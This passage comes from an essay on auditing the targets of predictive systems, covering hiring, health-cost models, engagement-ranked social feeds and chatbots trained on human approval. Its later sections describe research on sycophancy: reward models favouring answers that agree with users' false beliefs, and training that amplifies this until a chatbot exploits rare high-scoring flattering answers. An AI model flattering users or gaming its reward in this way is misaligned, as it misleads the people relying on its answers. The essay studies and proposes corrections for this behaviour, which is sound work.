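A clinic one-tenth the size of the health plan would have 800 members in group A and 200 in group B. If its cost target selected 44 members from group A and 6 from group B, the ratio would be 0.55, as before. But z would be only 1.45, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The clinic's target could be just as biased as the health plan's, and the auditor might still be unable to prove it.

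Combining data from several clinics would help, but adding up the raw numbers could hide differences between clinics, as it did between jobs at pymetrics. It is safer to measure the gap within each clinic and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger clinics. The auditor should also report the range of plausible values, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for evidence that there is no gap.

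Running many tests causes the opposite problem, because some gaps will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues included only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race, and at first found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of them. The number fell to 82 after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. An auditor who tries several targets, measures and cutoffs needs a similar correction, and should choose it before seeing the results.

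### When race data is missing

Organizations often don't know the race of the people they score. Race data was missing for about 60 percent of pymetrics applicants, and 83 percent of the New York City audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to automate these audits, also discuss data reliability in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

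Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, they could all belong to one group, and the tool could have selected all of them or none. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x),

where "selected" and "applicants" count only the members of the group whose race is known.

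Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not give their race. If the white rate stays at 50 percent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if all 200 were Black and rejected, to 1.08, if all were Black and selected. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below four-fifths. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

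An auditor with access to the tool's decisions can narrow the range, because they know how many of the 200 applicants it selected. If it selected 90, the ratio is lowest when all 110 rejected applicants are Black and none of the 90 selected are. It is highest when all 90 selected applicants are Black and none of the 110 rejected are. The range is then 0.81 to 0.99, so the ratio stays above four-fifths whatever the missing data are.

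Auditors can also estimate race. Mayer Brown (2024) says that New York's circular lets insurers use accepted statistical methods to infer whether someone belongs to a protected group, and does not expect them to collect more data about individuals. The tax researchers did this with names and neighborhoods. Auditors measuring need have to be especially careful with neighborhoods, because a group's members are easiest to identify in segregated areas. If access to care is also worst there, the auditor could overstate how far cost understates need in the group as a whole.

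### When the independent measure is biased

Unplanned admissions might not reflect illness equally well in both groups. Suppose members of group B have trouble seeing a regular doctor, so they go to the emergency room with problems that a regular doctor would have treated. Hospitals would then admit them more often than equally sick members of group A, and the audit would overstate their need.

The auditor can calculate how strong this bias would have to be to explain the result. In the top fifth of predicted cost, 27 percent of group B and 18 percent of group A were admitted to a hospital. For the groups to be equally sick, hospitals would have to admit members of group B 1.5 times as often as equally sick members of group A. The plan could look for evidence of a difference that large, for example by comparing how ill patients from each group were when they arrived. If hospitals admit group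 B less readily than group A, the real gap in need is larger than the one the auditor found.

A second measure with a different weakness is also useful. Laboratory results don't depend on a hospital's decision to admit someone, but they are missing for people who are never tested. If both measures show that group B is sicker at the same predicted cost, a single flaw is unlikely to explain both findings.

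If the measures disagree, the auditor can still use the overall gap to require a justification, because the gap does not depend on either measure. The audit could then find the cost target unjustified but be unable to recommend a replacement. In that case, the plan would have to collect better data or stop using the model to fill places.

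## Can the test cover targets that harm everyone?

The three-step test can't cover a target that harms every group equally, because the first step requires a disparity between groups. In the other two steps, an auditor asks whether the target tracks the intended outcome and whether another target would do better. Neither question requires dividing people by race or sex. But something has to replace the disparity as the reason for requiring a justification, or every model would need one.

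Suppose an app chooses posts by predicting clicks, and users are glad to have seen 40 percent of the posts it shows them. With a better target, the figure would be 60 percent. If both figures are the same for men and women and for every racial group, the ratio between groups is 1, which passes the four-fifths rule. No user would have a disparate-impact claim, even though the choice of target deprives all of them of a third of the posts they would have been glad to see.

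### Engagement as the target of a feed

Social-media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as replies and shares. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. If the feed is supposed to show people posts they value, engagement is a proxy target, because people also reply to posts that annoy them.

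*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference among 806 American Twitter users recruited over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They also described the emotions in each tweet and, if it was political, any hostility toward the other side.

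The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
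| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so the algorithm was achieving something close to its target. But users said they liked its choices only slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. An auditor could therefore pass or fail the target depending on whether the audit counted all tweets or only political ones. Milli and colleagues had registered their outcomes in advance, so they could not have picked the less flattering comparison after seeing the results.

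They then tried another target, re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, but mostly because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

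The re-ranking was exploratory and used very few tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on polarization over up to three months.

### The second and third steps without groups

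To do without groups, an auditor can take the earlier conditions for a less discriminatory target and replace the gap between groups with a measure of harm, H. With V for effectiveness and δ for the tolerated loss of it, target b is a less harmful alternative to target a when

V_b ≥ V_a − δ and H_b < H_a.

Let V be how much users want to see the tweets, and H the hostility in them. Compared with engagement ranking, chronological order is 0.06 standard deviations worse on V and 0.24 better on H. It is therefore a less harmful alternative if the auditor tolerates a loss of 0.1 on V, but not if the auditor tolerates no loss. If V is instead time spent on the platform, chronological order also does worse. As with health spending, the result depends on what the system is for.

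The ranking by users' own answers is harder to judge because it would score well on V simply from being based on the same answers. An independent measure might be whether people say a week later that their time on the platform was worthwhile.

The second step, in which the platform must justify its target, also still applies, but it is vulnerable to the circular defense. A platform that says its goal is advertising revenue can easily justify predicting engagement. But if it has told users that the feed shows them what matters to them, an auditor can hold it to that claim and ask for evidence.

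### Human approval as the target of a chatbot

Developers train chatbots partly by having raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring answers, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. The intended outcome is a good answer, but the target is approval, which a flattering answer can win without being right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't.

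Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot. In the standard reward model, the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between the scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. To match those choices, the reward model must score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealized version of the training, the odds that the chatbot agrees are then multiplied by e^(0.41β), where β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. A chatbot that originally agreed 30 percent of the time would agree 39 percent of the time with β at 1, and 76 percent with β at 5.

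The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken view to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Approval is therefore a usable target for most of these questions but a harmful one for a large minority.

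Raters may be less fond of flattery than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human choices between answers. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer and how often they preferred the less validating one. The last column gives the difference when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

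| Dataset | More validating | Less validating | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. The last column is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows no such preference. The prompts and answers also differed, so the raters may not explain the whole contrast, but "human approval" is evidently not a single target, since it depends on whose approval the developer collects and how.

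These findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because training can amplify a weak preference. They also suggest two alternatives for the third step. A developer could collect ratings differently, or it could correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose using

corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. In the example above, setting λ to 0.41 would return the chatbot to agreeing 30 percent of the time, whatever the value of β. The researchers proved that a penalty of this form is the smallest change to the trained chatbot that stops sycophancy from increasing, but they did not test it. Earlier work had found that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy. The difficulty is recognizing A reliably, since a chatbot under training may find answers that flatter the user without triggering the penalty.

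### Is a mismatch enough to object?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a system can be illegitimate without treating any group worse than another. Their subject is machine learning that predicts individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. These include the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, Allegheny County's screening tool and COMPAS, which scores defendants before trial. Their argument about targets runs as follows:

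1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. If the target differs from the intended outcome, accuracy in predicting the target does not establish accuracy about what matters. If the difference also varies by group, the claim of fairness fails too.
3. A system that does not live up to the claims made for it has no legitimate power over people.
4. Developers should therefore have to justify such a system before using it, and the public should not have to prove that it does harm.

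The mismatch is one of seven objections, which also include the difficulty of predicting people's lives at all and the lack of ways to contest a decision. To illustrate them, Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. The roads end up less safe than the state promised, which harms everyone who uses them.

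The second premise is sound, and it applies to any proxy target. The fourth is harder to apply, because Wang and colleagues say that some mismatch will nearly always exist. If a mismatch alone creates a presumption against a system, the presumption covers almost every system and can't separate bad targets from tolerable ones. They partly answer this by asking for stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice, when a government makes the decision, or when the decision imposes a burden. Their position also comes close to the third step of the legal test, because they accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its faults in place or cause other serious harm.

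A workable replacement for the first step could combine these conditions with evidence. An auditor would demand a justification if the stakes were high and an independent measure showed that the target performed clearly worse than a simple baseline, such as chronological order. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers a less demanding version, in which organizations discuss and document answers to a set of questions about validity when deciding whether to build a tool.

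Either approach usually takes more work than the legal first step, because showing a mismatch requires evidence about the intended outcome. Disparities have also helped researchers decide where to look. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of a mismatch in only three of their eight cases (COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the cost algorithm), and all three had drawn scrutiny over race. The evidence for the other five was partial or circumstantial.

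Their definition would arguably cover a feed, since it covers a case they consider low-stakes, in which a travel agency predicts who might take a vacation and advertises to those people. It would not cover a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a rater will choose, not anyone's future. The objection to the mismatch applies to both feeds and reward models.

### Reasonable alternative design

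Product-liability law already has a test that does not require a disparity. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* quotes an influential 1998 restatement of the law, under which a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". Some states, including Connecticut, do not require the plaintiff to propose an alternative. Under the older consumer-expectation test, the plaintiff instead shows that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

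| | Disparate impact in employment | Reasonable alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a claim | A disparity between protected groups | An injury from the product |
| What the defendant must prove | That the practice is job related and necessary | Nothing comparable, although the court considers the product's benefits |
| What the plaintiff's alternative must do | Serve the same purpose with less disparity | Reduce the risk at a reasonable cost |
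| Small losses spread over every user | Not covered | Rarely covered |

For an auditor, the main addition is a way to compare designs by the harm they do to anyone. The tie-breaking feed that Milli and colleagues tried and the reward penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived both have the form of an alternative design. But the test does not require the developer to show that its target measures the right thing, and the plaintiff must have an injury they can trace to the product. One person could not prove in court that a feed had made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents, even if it had that effect on millions of people.

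In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because federal law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. A complaint about the ranking target could be harder to win, since ranking is closer to choosing among other people's posts.

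In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general while denying their allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Under the judgment, Meta cuts teenagers off after two hours a day, locks them out overnight and hides like counts by default (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). These measures limit teenagers' exposure to the feed but don't change what it predicts. In October, Meta settled another addiction case that was due for trial in November (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026). As with disparate impact, settlements have kept courts from ruling on many of the design choices.

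Chatbot cases are at an earlier stage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app. A federal court in Florida held that the app counts as a product if the defect lies in its design and not in the ideas it expresses, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. A reward model that favors flattery is arguably a matter of design. OpenAI, which faces a consolidated group of cases, calls ChatGPT a service. Another problem, according to National Law Review, is that developers can't trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. A plaintiff might avoid that problem by comparing two training methods over many conversations, but would still have to show that the method caused the injury. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the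 defense side, lists injury, causation and a feasible alternative among the remaining limits on such claims.

The law firm McGuireWoods asks whether a safer algorithm is simply a less effective one. The answer depends on how effectiveness is measured, as it does for health spending. A chatbot that corrects its users might win fewer votes from raters but give more accurate answers.

### Models without a single target

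A tax or health model usually has one target that an auditor can name. A general-purpose chatbot is trained first to predict text, then on human ratings, and often also on scores from automated judges or tests of whether an answer is correct. It also has no single intended outcome, because users need different things from it. Agreement can be right for someone who is bereaved but dangerous for someone checking a drug dose.

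Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model's training and the information in its prompt can both increase sycophancy. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on rewards from an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. In a separate test of 14 finished models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, and replacing human approval with a better training target would not remove that profile.

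Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. An auditor could likewise judge the whole chatbot for a particular use. To find the cause, the auditor would have to change one layer at a time, as these researchers did, and would need the developer's cooperation to change anything that happens in training.

### Targets that stop working

A target can also pass an audit and fail later because people adapt to it. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by the years of life a transplant was expected to add. It was rejected partly because it would have favored patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, weakening the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys. On social media, people may learn to write the kind of post that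 engagement ranking rewards. Such posts then fill the chronological feed too, so an auditor who uses that feed as a baseline will underestimate the damage.

Models adapt as well. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward can favor correction on average and still produce sycophancy under stronger training. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5. Of every 100 agreeing answers, 99 score 0 and one, which is unusually charming, scores 5. The average for agreement is only 0.05, so an auditor who compared averages would approve the reward. If the chatbot originally agrees 30 percent of the time, the same formula gives these results:

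| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 97% |

Light training makes the chatbot more honest, but heavier training makes it agree almost every time, because it learns to produce the rare answer that scores 5. An auditor therefore has to test the chatbot at the training strength the developer uses, and retest it whenever that changes.
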